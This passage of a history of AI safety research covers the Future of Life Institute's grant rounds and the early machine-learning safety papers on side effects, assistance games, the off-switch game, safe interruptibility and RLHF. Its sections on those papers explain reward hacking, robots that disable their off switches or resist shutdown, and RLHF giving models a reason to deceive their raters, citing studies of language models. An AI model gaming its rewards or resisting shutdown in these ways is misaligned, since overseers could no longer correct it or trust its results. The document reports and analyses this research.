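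Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering dropping out for this reason. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never got to ask why, but it suspected that the budget pressure was partly responsible, and that this was one reason cutting-edge subjects such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, were under-represented among the winners.

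### The limit of $2 million a year

Musk required FLI to pay out the first $6 million over three years, at $2 million a year. This was difficult because FLI was choosing all its winners at once, and some of them wanted money for only one or two years.

Suppose that $0.5 million of the first year's money goes to one-year projects and the other $1.5 million to three-year projects, in millions of dollars:

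| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year projects | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| One-year projects | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unspent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

FLI cannot fill the gap in the second and third years by choosing more three-year projects at the start, because that would push first-year spending over $2 million. So $1 million of the $6 million stays unspent, even though FLI has just rejected good proposals for lack of funds.

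A second donor can solve this problem by giving money without the condition. If that donor pays $0.5 million for the one-year projects, FLI can spend all of Musk's $2 million a year on three-year projects. Total spending then rises from $5 million to $6.5 million, so in this example the second donor's $0.5 million adds $1.5 million of research.

Open Philanthropy told FLI around May that it planned to give at least $1 million, and settled on $1,186,000 after attending the panel's meeting in June. It chose that amount so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Lempel also asked applicants with one- or two-year plans to spread their budgets over three years, and many agreed. Open Philanthropy later thought about ten projects would have been somewhat less valuable without his work on their budgets.

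### The winners

Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced 37 winning teams. They consisted of 32 projects, one centre and four grants for meetings and education. Ten of the grants give an idea of the range:

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Research centre on AI strategy, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
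| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn people's values | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety and ethical limits in group decisions | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Learning systems that detect their own failures | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Tom Dietterich, Oregon State | Caution in unforeseen situations | $200,000 |
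| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control over autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Taxes and subsidies in an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Oversight by predicting a human's decisions | $50,000 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching machines values through humanlike concepts | $20,000 |

Bostrom's centre received the maximum grant the call allowed and was the only centre FLI funded. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported the grant as £1 million for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised. Over three years, this came to $500,000 a year for the two institutes together, when FHI's whole budget was about $1 million. FHI grew by a third in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*, although it had other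 new donors by then.

Even a modest grant made a difference to some of the smaller organisations. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. Her project, AI Impacts, collected evidence on when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress was likely to come in sudden jumps.

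Several winners were leaders of their profession. Dietterich was president of the AAAI, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was a former AAAI president, and Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* contains plain-language summaries of the projects. In his, Dietterich wrote that early AI researchers worked on problems like chess, where the program has complete information. From the 1980s they worked on uncertainty, building programs that assigned probabilities to known gaps in their information. Dietterich wanted to build systems that could handle situations their designers had not thought of at all. These systems would look for signs that a situation was unlike any they had encountered before, rule out actions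 that might be unsafe before choosing the most useful of the rest, and ask people for help.

Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, in which programs infer people's preferences from their behavior. These programs usually assume that people choose the best way to get what they want. If a driver takes a slow road home because she doesn't know about a faster one, such a program will conclude that she prefers the slow road. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for ignorance, procrastination and impulse.

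Christiano's $50,000 funded work on a problem with human supervision. Having people approve every decision a machine makes becomes slow and expensive as the machine gets better and faster. He proposed training the machine to do what a human operator would have done if asked. He noted that the machine might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might not understand the decision well enough to give useful guidance.

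### How the money compared with the plan

The individual grants in FLI's 2015 list add up to $6,704,830. Sorted by subject, they compare with the plan as follows:

| Area | Planned share | Actual share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% | $4.03 million |
| Policy (Bostrom's centre) | 20% | 22% | $1.50 million |
| Law, ethics, economics and strategy | 15% | 11% | $0.72 million |
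| Education and meetings | 15% | 7% | $0.45 million |

Three projects in the third row, including Grace's, dealt with forecasting and strategy and could just as well count as policy. Moving them would raise policy to 26 percent and reduce law, ethics and economics to 7 percent. Either way, computer science gained most and education lost most. This also fits CSER's (2015) statement on the day of the pledge that a majority would go to technical research.

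Some of the technical money went to fairly conventional computer science, such as $200,000 to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon for faster verification of software that controls physical machines. Only one of the 32 projects has deep networks in its title, a study by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. It received $121,642, less than 2 percent of the total. Other winners may have used neural networks without naming them in their titles, but the small share supports Open Philanthropy's impression. The shortage of work on deep networks now looks like the programme's most serious gap, because nearly all the systems that people worry about are deep networks. The mistake was more forgivable in early 2015, when nobody knew which kind of AI would get furthest and Open Philanthropy had hoped for a wide range of approaches.

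Budgets were also low. The 32 projects received an average of about $149,000 each, ten got less than the call's approximate minimum of $100,000, and none came near $500,000.

FLI has published several totals for the programme. The "$11M" in one headline is Musk's $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million. The "about $7 million" in the press release and the "$7.1M" in the annual report roughly match the nearly $7.2 million available for the first round, which was $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's contribution. The listed grants come to $6.7 million, about $480,000 less than that. Fees may account for some of the difference, and the yearly limit may have stopped FLI from using all of Musk's $6 million.

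FLI's current web page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a lower figure of $6.5 million. This may be what the grantees eventually received, because FLI paid most grants one year at a time and made later payments depend on progress. Its yearly accounts fit the lower figure reasonably well. Going by the percentages in those accounts, FLI spent about $2.6 million on AI research in 2015, $2.2 million in 2016 and $1.2 million in 2017, or about $6 million in total, and it was still paying some first-round grants in 2018.

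### What the first round produced

When Open Philanthropy wrote its assessment in April 2017, the projects had been running for a year and a half. Open Philanthropy repeated the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, which also appears in the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

The second number includes every workshop that a grantee took part in. Elsewhere in the same report, FLI says its grants paid for only 15 workshops, along with five academic courses. The following year the grantees produced another 33 papers, according to FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). FLI also brought the 37 teams together for two days at Asilomar in January 2017, just before its second conference.

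Open Philanthropy sorted the projects to try to judge whether the research was useful and whether it would have happened anyway, which paper counts do not show. Daniel Dewey, who did most of the sorting, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition, and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It was less interested in six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants had gone to people and groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, who would probably have done similar work anyway. Two grants went to a rationality training centre and its summer school, which Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

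These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants, so Dewey did not comment on at least eight projects. He was clearly favourable about 13, roughly a third of the total. That is a respectable result for a first attempt in a field with little track record, especially since the panel had expected to take risks. But Dewey had low confidence in his judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work.

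Open Philanthropy looked more closely at what difference its own $1,186,000 had made. When it decided to give, about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff. Based on their first-year reports, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's contribution was about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average project grant, but FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other projects' budgets. Lempel concluded that the benefits justified the money, but was less sure that they justified the large amount of time he had spent.

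The low budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected one graduate student to cost. A professor with a grant this small has little choice but to combine it with other funding, so the safety project has to share staff with the work that funding supports.

In the assessment's most damaging criticism, Open Philanthropy said, without naming anyone, that it had become more worried about proposals that address safety in name while the researchers carry on with their existing work. Some of the papers on FLI's own list show how hard it is to tell such work from real safety research. One by Aijun Bai and Stuart Russell improves a method for planning ahead by grouping similar situations together, and FLI praises it in its summary for giving artificial agents more foresight. That makes an agent more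 capable, which the call had explicitly excluded as a goal. Another, from Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford, analyses hash functions, a standard tool of computer science, as a way to estimate probabilities with guaranteed accuracy. Such estimates can make a self-driving car safer, so the connection to safety is real, but the group might well have written the same paper without FLI.

Relabelled work can still be useful. If a respected professor describes ordinary research on reliability as AI safety, students learn that the subject is acceptable, and a few of them may go on to the harder problems. Open Philanthropy thought the programme's benefits included this kind of legitimacy and new lines of research, but it had no way to measure either.

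The grants may have had two more concrete effects, both on government funding. When the NSF asked for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, Russell persuaded it to include some language similar to FLI's. An NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so the letter may have contributed more to this than the grants did. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection with DARPA's programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence of one.

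Because of the way Musk's money arrived, FLI issued a three-year grant as three one-year grants. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan, since a university may hesitate to let a professor hire somebody for three years on a grant that officially lasts for one.

### Three grantees

Christiano, a doctoral student when he won his $50,000, had the most influential later career. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on training AI systems with human judgements. In 2021 he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

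Evans stayed at Oxford for several years and won another $225,000 from FLI in 2018 for research on answering hard questions by dividing them among many people or machines. He later founded Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley that studies deception and other unwanted behaviour in language models.

Ermon was the only other lead researcher to win grants in both rounds, receiving $250,000 in 2015 and $100,000 in 2018. He became better known for work on image-generating programs, and co-founded Inception, a company that builds language models.

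FLI can take only limited credit for the first two careers, because both men were committed to the subject before 2015, and $50,000 is a small part of what Christiano's education and later research cost. The competition was better at finding such people early than at bringing new ones into the field. Ermon, by contrast, came from mainstream machine learning, where FLI hoped to recruit. He did enough safety research to win a second grant, but his main work moved towards building more capable systems.

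### The 2018 round and the rest of the money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a second competition in December 2017. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) restricted this round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can outperform people on all cognitive tasks, because other funders by then supported research on the safety of existing systems. Projects on present-day systems qualified only if they were a necessary step towards making AGI safe. FLI planned to spend about 70 percent of the funding on technical research and 30 percent on everything else.

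In its rules, FLI said that it was very sensitive to "fishing for money", meaning relabelling an existing research programme to fit the call, which was the problem that worried Open Philanthropy. It would reject such proposals and would not renew any it had funded by mistake. FLI still expected to make small grants, of $50,000 to $400,000, and kept the 15 percent cap on overheads.

This round had less money and harder competition. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applicants who requested $47 million. Ten of them shared $2 million, about 4% of the amount requested. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe of Yale for a programme on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a general AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model a race between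 AI developers and find out what would make them keep to a safety agreement. Dafoe's and Han's grants made up a quarter of the round, close to the share that FLI had planned for non-technical work.

Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirms that both rounds were funded from Musk's original $10 million pledge. Musk had allotted $6 million to the first round and the second used $2 million, which leaves $2 million. The remainder is nearer $2.5 million if the first-round grants totalled $6.7 million and Open Philanthropy's share was spent in full.

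What happened to this last part is unclear. Musk may never have paid it, or FLI may have used it for something other than the two competitions. Teslarati reports that the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2022, but nothing connects that gift with the 2015 pledge.

FLI no longer depends on Musk. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made a major gift in 2021. FLI's *Finances* lists $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2025, about four times the first round's total. FLI now refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI, including Musk's SpaceXAI.

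## What did the first machine-learning papers on safety contribute?

In 2016 and 2017 a few researchers, mostly at Google, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, published five papers that treated AI safety as a problem in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience. Earlier safety writers had mostly reasoned about machines that nobody could build. The new papers dealt with learning methods already in use, or with simple mathematical models of a person and a robot, and two of them reported experiments. One method, training a program on people's comparisons of its behaviour, later became a standard step in making chatbots.

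### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. The paper covered accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a learning system's designer did not intend. They thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make the discussion speculative and imprecise, so they illustrated all five problems with an office-cleaning robot.

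"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" grouped five problems by their cause. Side effects and reward hacking happen when the designer writes down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that people can judge but that are impractical to judge often. In the other two problems, the objective is right but the system still does harm, either while it is learning (safe exploration) or because it learned under different conditions (distributional shift).

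Side effects are damage that the objective ignores. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but cannot list everything else the robot might break. A penalty for any change to the room looks more general, but it also gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

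Another idea was to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. A standard measure of influence, called empowerment, roughly counts how many different futures an agent can choose between. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives very little influence by this measure, because it offers only two choices. A robot with this penalty might also smash the vase immediately, to remove the option of breaking it later.

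Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing what the designer wanted, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did later that year. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If a designer notices that clean offices go with heavy use of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested ten defences and expected none of them to solve the problem completely. One was a trip wire, a loophole that designers leave open on purpose so they can stop any system that uses it. They warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and cheat somewhere else, which is the closest their list comes to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

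The example for scalable oversight is the robot having to tell lost property from rubbish. It should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask the staff about every object. It has to combine a few careful human judgements with easily obtained signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and learn when those signals are unreliable. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, and showing the program its reward in only a tenth of the attempts.

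Safe exploration is a problem because a learning system has to try things. A cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers who trained robot helicopters programmed an emergency manoeuvre for when the helicopter flew too close to the ground. That approach works if the designers know all the dangers in advance, which they probably won't for a system that runs a power grid.

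Distributional shift is the difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals on an office floor, or wash an office pet with soap. Some of the paper's authors had seen a related failure in speech recognition, where systems trained on clear recordings did badly on noisy ones but still assigned high confidence to their mistakes. A safe system therefore has to perform well most of the time and detect when it is performing badly.

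The contribution of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was to restate worries from the philosophical literature in a form that a graduate student could test. Bostrom's perverse instantiation is the same failure as the robot that closes its eyes, but only the robot can be tested in a laboratory. The paper contained no experiments, and researchers had already studied safe exploration and distributional shift for years. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind turned several of the problems into tiny grid worlds, where they scored a program on both the reward it could see and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these tests with programs built on language models.

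The weak point of this approach is that methods that work on small systems may not work on powerful ones. A method that prevents broken vases in a simulated room may fail with a system that understands it is being tested. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems they described to become more important as AI improved, and they were right about reward hacking.

### Learning what a person wants

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley addressed the problem of giving a robot the wrong objective. They proposed that the robot's only fixed objective should be to serve a person whose wishes it has to find out.

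Inverse reinforcement learning already let a program infer people's goals by watching them, but it had two flaws. First, a robot that watches somebody in the morning will learn that people want coffee, and if it adopts that goal as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of satisfying the person's wishes. Second, the method assumes that the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, whereas somebody who wants to teach a robot to make coffee will explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try.

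Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot watches what the human does and updates its beliefs about the reward.

Their example uses office supplies. Suppose a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is somewhere between 0 and 1 and the robot begins with no idea where. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples, and her choices work out like this:

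| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

When she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she probably likes staples much better than paperclips. If she makes one of each instead, she corrects that impression, losing 0.02 on her own turn but gaining 4.1 on the robot's. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) to her, while making one of each leads to a total of 51. She should therefore make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, and a robot that assumes she is considering only her own turn will misread that choice.

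They also tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to find the valuable areas of a map. Across 500 random sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach gave better results than those that went straight for the highest reward. The teacher was also a program, so the experiment did not show how well real people teach. In their mathematics, the researchers also assumed that the human and the robot could agree on their strategies beforehand, which the researchers conceded is infeasible.

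Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives their three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

For years researchers could solve such games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents the first method that works on a larger scale, an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. The person could be trying to build any of more than 10^400 things, and the assistant plans its moves while predicting what the person will do next. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. This is progress, but nine years after the original paper the method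 had been shown to work in a building game, while companies had trained their chatbots another way.

### The off-switch game

The same Berkeley group then used this model to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. Utility indifference, the compensation scheme from the corrigibility work, could at best leave a robot with no preference about its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found conditions under which the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

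The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait. She can then let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which it is. The three options then have these expected values:

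- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she will press the switch only when the plan would hurt her. Her decision prevents a loss of 10 in four cases out of ten, so waiting is worth 4 more on average than acting. If the robot disabled the switch, it would lose the information her decision provides. A random shutdown by lightning would give it no information about the plan, so it would still have a reason to protect itself from lightning.

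The result depends on the human choosing well and the robot being unsure. The next table shows what happens when either condition weakens. An error means that the human stops a good plan or allows a bad one.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 10% of the time | Wait, she errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
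| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will wait for her only if she errs less often than it expects to be wrong itself. If it is 60 percent confident, it will accept an error rate of up to 40 percent. At 95 percent confidence the limit falls to 5 percent, and a completely certain robot won't wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake.

People would sometimes want a robot to prevent them from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But if a robot's designers left something out and its plan is really worth −10, a robot that is 100 percent confident in the plan will treat a person's attempt to stop it as a human error.

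The paper itself uses a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows a plan worth U is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she chooses wrongly about 27 percent of the time when the plan is worth plus or minus 10, but only about 5 percent of the time at plus or minus 30. This is reasonable for everyday decisions. It is less convincing for very advanced AI, because the decisions with the highest stakes could also be the ones that people understand least.

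Making robots extremely unsure of themselves would not solve the problem either, because a robot that overestimates its own uncertainty becomes less useful. In the paper's model, this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The paper also assumes that the robot can learn about her wishes only from her decision. If it could find out on its own, it would expect to gain 6 by disabling the switch, investigating and deciding for itself, compared with 5 from waiting for somebody who errs a tenth of the time.

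Later theorists have mostly confirmed the result and narrowed it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves again that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, and that with an imperfect human, uncertainty is necessary for it to leave the switch alone. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, since the 60 percent robot in the table disables the switch when the human's choices are no better than chance. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which even a robot that shares the human's goals may resist shutdown, because the human lacks information the robot has and so, from its point of view, makes mistakes.

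*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys their instructions. This makes the problem harder, because a good enough assistant has a reason to disobey, and a bad one that thinks it is good will reason the same way. Some theorists have looked for approaches that don't rely on uncertainty. Elliott Thornley, for example, has proposed agents that have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one.

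Experiments such as Palisade's 2025 shutdown tests are better evidence than the theorem of how present-day language models behave. The theorem doesn't directly predict their behavior, because it assumes a machine with an explicit list of probabilities about what its user wants, and nobody gives these models such a list.

### Interruptions during training

The robot in the off-switch game already knows how to reason about its situation. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied a robot that is still learning and asked whether repeated interruptions would teach it to avoid them.

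Their robot works in a warehouse. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outdoors therefore earns the robot at most 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay in. The operator only wanted to keep it dry but has accidentally changed its task.

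Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward each action leads to. Q-learning updates these estimates by assuming that the best available action comes next, so it does not matter if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action that really comes next, so forced actions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the interruptions leave the program enough chances to explore, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

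The proofs left out a family of algorithms that adjust a program's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether all of these could easily be made safe. Developers now mostly use such algorithms when they apply reinforcement learning to language models. The method also did not cover scheduled shutdowns, such as when a robot has advance notice that it will be switched off at 2 a.m. and should first put down what it is carrying.

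### Teaching by comparison

The most influential of the five papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), came a year later. It addressed how to train programs on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot define it. A good backflip, for example, is hard to define in a formula and most people cannot demonstrate one, but anybody can watch two attempts and say which looks better.

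Their system repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts in a game or a simulated world, trying to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices, and its predictions become the program's reward.

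The reward model gives each clip a score, r. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is taken to be

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If the scores are 3 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip about 88 percent of the time. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people mainly about pairs of clips where the models' predictions differed.

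The reward model makes the method practical, because a program may need thousands of hours of play to learn a game and nobody could watch all of it. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest. The raters were mostly contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds over each comparison. For the video games, the researchers estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

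On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as programs trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the program trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars before it had managed to pass any. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

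The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well an untrained person would have done.

The most instructive result was that when the researchers collected all their feedback at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what a good game is. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that a learned idea of what people like can fit all the examples and still go wrong in new situations. The researchers fixed this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the program's behaviour changed.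 That works in Pong because anyone can see the problem and an endless rally does no harm before it is corrected.

### From video clips to chatbots

This approach is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the 2017 paper the primary reference, but it also describes predecessors such as TAMER, in which people scored a program's actions one at a time. Christiano and colleagues showed that the idea also worked with large neural networks and much more complicated tasks.

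To use the method on a language model, developers replace the two clips with two answers to the same question. People choose the answer they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022. After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. RLHF helped turn such models into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. The method therefore made AI more useful and easier to sell as well as better behaved, and the two effects are hard to separate.

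RLHF's reliance on human judgement is both a strength and a limit. People reward what looks good to them, so the method favours a convincing wrong answer over an unconvincing right one when the rater can't tell the difference. *AssistanceZero* lists incentives for deceptive behaviour among the main drawbacks of RLHF. This is the scalable oversight problem from 2016, except that people now have to judge a long report or a large computer program rather than the handling of a stray phone.

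Developers have since added other kinds of reward, such as automatic tests of whether a model's code runs, and models have learned to exploit these too. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report published by MIRI, Rogero (2026) explains that user ratings only stand in for helpful conversation, just as passing a test only stands in for working code. In one of the report's examples, some OpenAI models learned in training to mention creatures such as goblins. OpenAI used their outputs to train new models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. Amodei and colleagues had warned about such feedback loops ten years earlier, using the example of an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them even more popular.

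Asking a model to behave does not reliably help. In one test that MIRI describes, the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original instructions, 70 percent with instructions not to reward hack, and 95 percent with instructions to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The differences may be partly chance, but neither request came close to stopping the cheating.

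### Who paid for the papers

The papers' acknowledgements show how far the 2015 grants reached into this work:

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Support that the paper acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, five problems | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | FLI grant to Christiano; Google Brain |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistance games | Berkeley | FLI; DARPA; two Berkeley research centres; an NSF fellowship |
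| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off switch | Berkeley; one author also at OpenAI and another institute | FLI; Open Philanthropy; two Berkeley research centres; NSF |
| Orseau and Armstrong, interruptions | DeepMind, FHI, MIRI | Thanks to Alexander Tamas |
| Christiano and colleagues, preferences | OpenAI, DeepMind | OpenAI and DeepMind |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has the clearest link to FLI's 2015 grants, because it gives the number of Christiano's grant. He was one of six authors, and three of the others worked at Google. The two Berkeley papers acknowledge FLI without giving a grant number. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both, held one of the 2015 grants, so the acknowledgements very probably refer to that grant. In his project summary on FLI's list, he wrote that machines have to allow for human limitations, a problem the off-switch game would later run into. His example was that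 people have not cured cancer, but a machine should not conclude that they don't care about it.

Both Berkeley papers also acknowledge NSF support, and the one on assistance games lists DARPA as well. FLI had wanted to fund work that these two agencies would probably turn down, but the same researchers received both FLI and federal money. The acknowledgements do not show which grant paid for which part of the work.

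*Safely Interruptible Agents* does not mention an FLI grant. The technology investor Alexander Tamas appears to have paid for Armstrong's position, since the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the paper calls Armstrong the Alexander Tamas Fellow.

The paper on human preferences names no outside funder. Christiano's FLI project, on predicting a human operator's decisions, had a similar aim to the paper's model, which predicts human choices. But by 2017 he was working at OpenAI. That company and DeepMind supplied the researchers, and the paper thanks both for a supportive environment.

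## What rules and standards did the field try to set, and what became of them?

Between 2010 and 2018, researchers, companies and standards bodies began at least six attempts to set rules for people who build robots and AI. The earliest produced principles that nobody could test or enforce. Standards bodies have since finished several technical standards, and auditors certify companies against one of them. American state laws introduced binding rules for the most advanced AI in 2025 and 2026. These rules mainly require each company to publish and follow its own safety plan.

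### Why not Asimov's laws?

The best-known rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. His robots may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. They must obey people unless that breaks the first rule, and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the first two.

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) explains why Asimov's laws would not work in practice. A robot cannot know every way somebody might come to harm, and even people get confused about what instructions mean. In Asimov's own stories, robots and people find loopholes. The laws also rank preventing harm above obedience, so a kitchen robot asked for toast should ignore the request if it could be helping a person in danger down the street. Nor do the laws account for probability. If a one-in-a-million chance of harm counts, the robot will hardly ever do as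 it is told, and if it doesn't count, somebody has to choose a cut-off.

Boden and colleagues objected most to addressing laws to robots at all. They regarded robots as tools and thought any rules should apply to the people who design, sell and use them, and their objection led to rules of that kind. Yudkowsky had earlier objected to built-in rules because a machine able to rewrite itself could drop them, and his objection led to research on goals.

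Some writers had already proposed rules for people as well as robots. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* reprints three laws that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The other two apply to the robot itself.

### The UK's five rules

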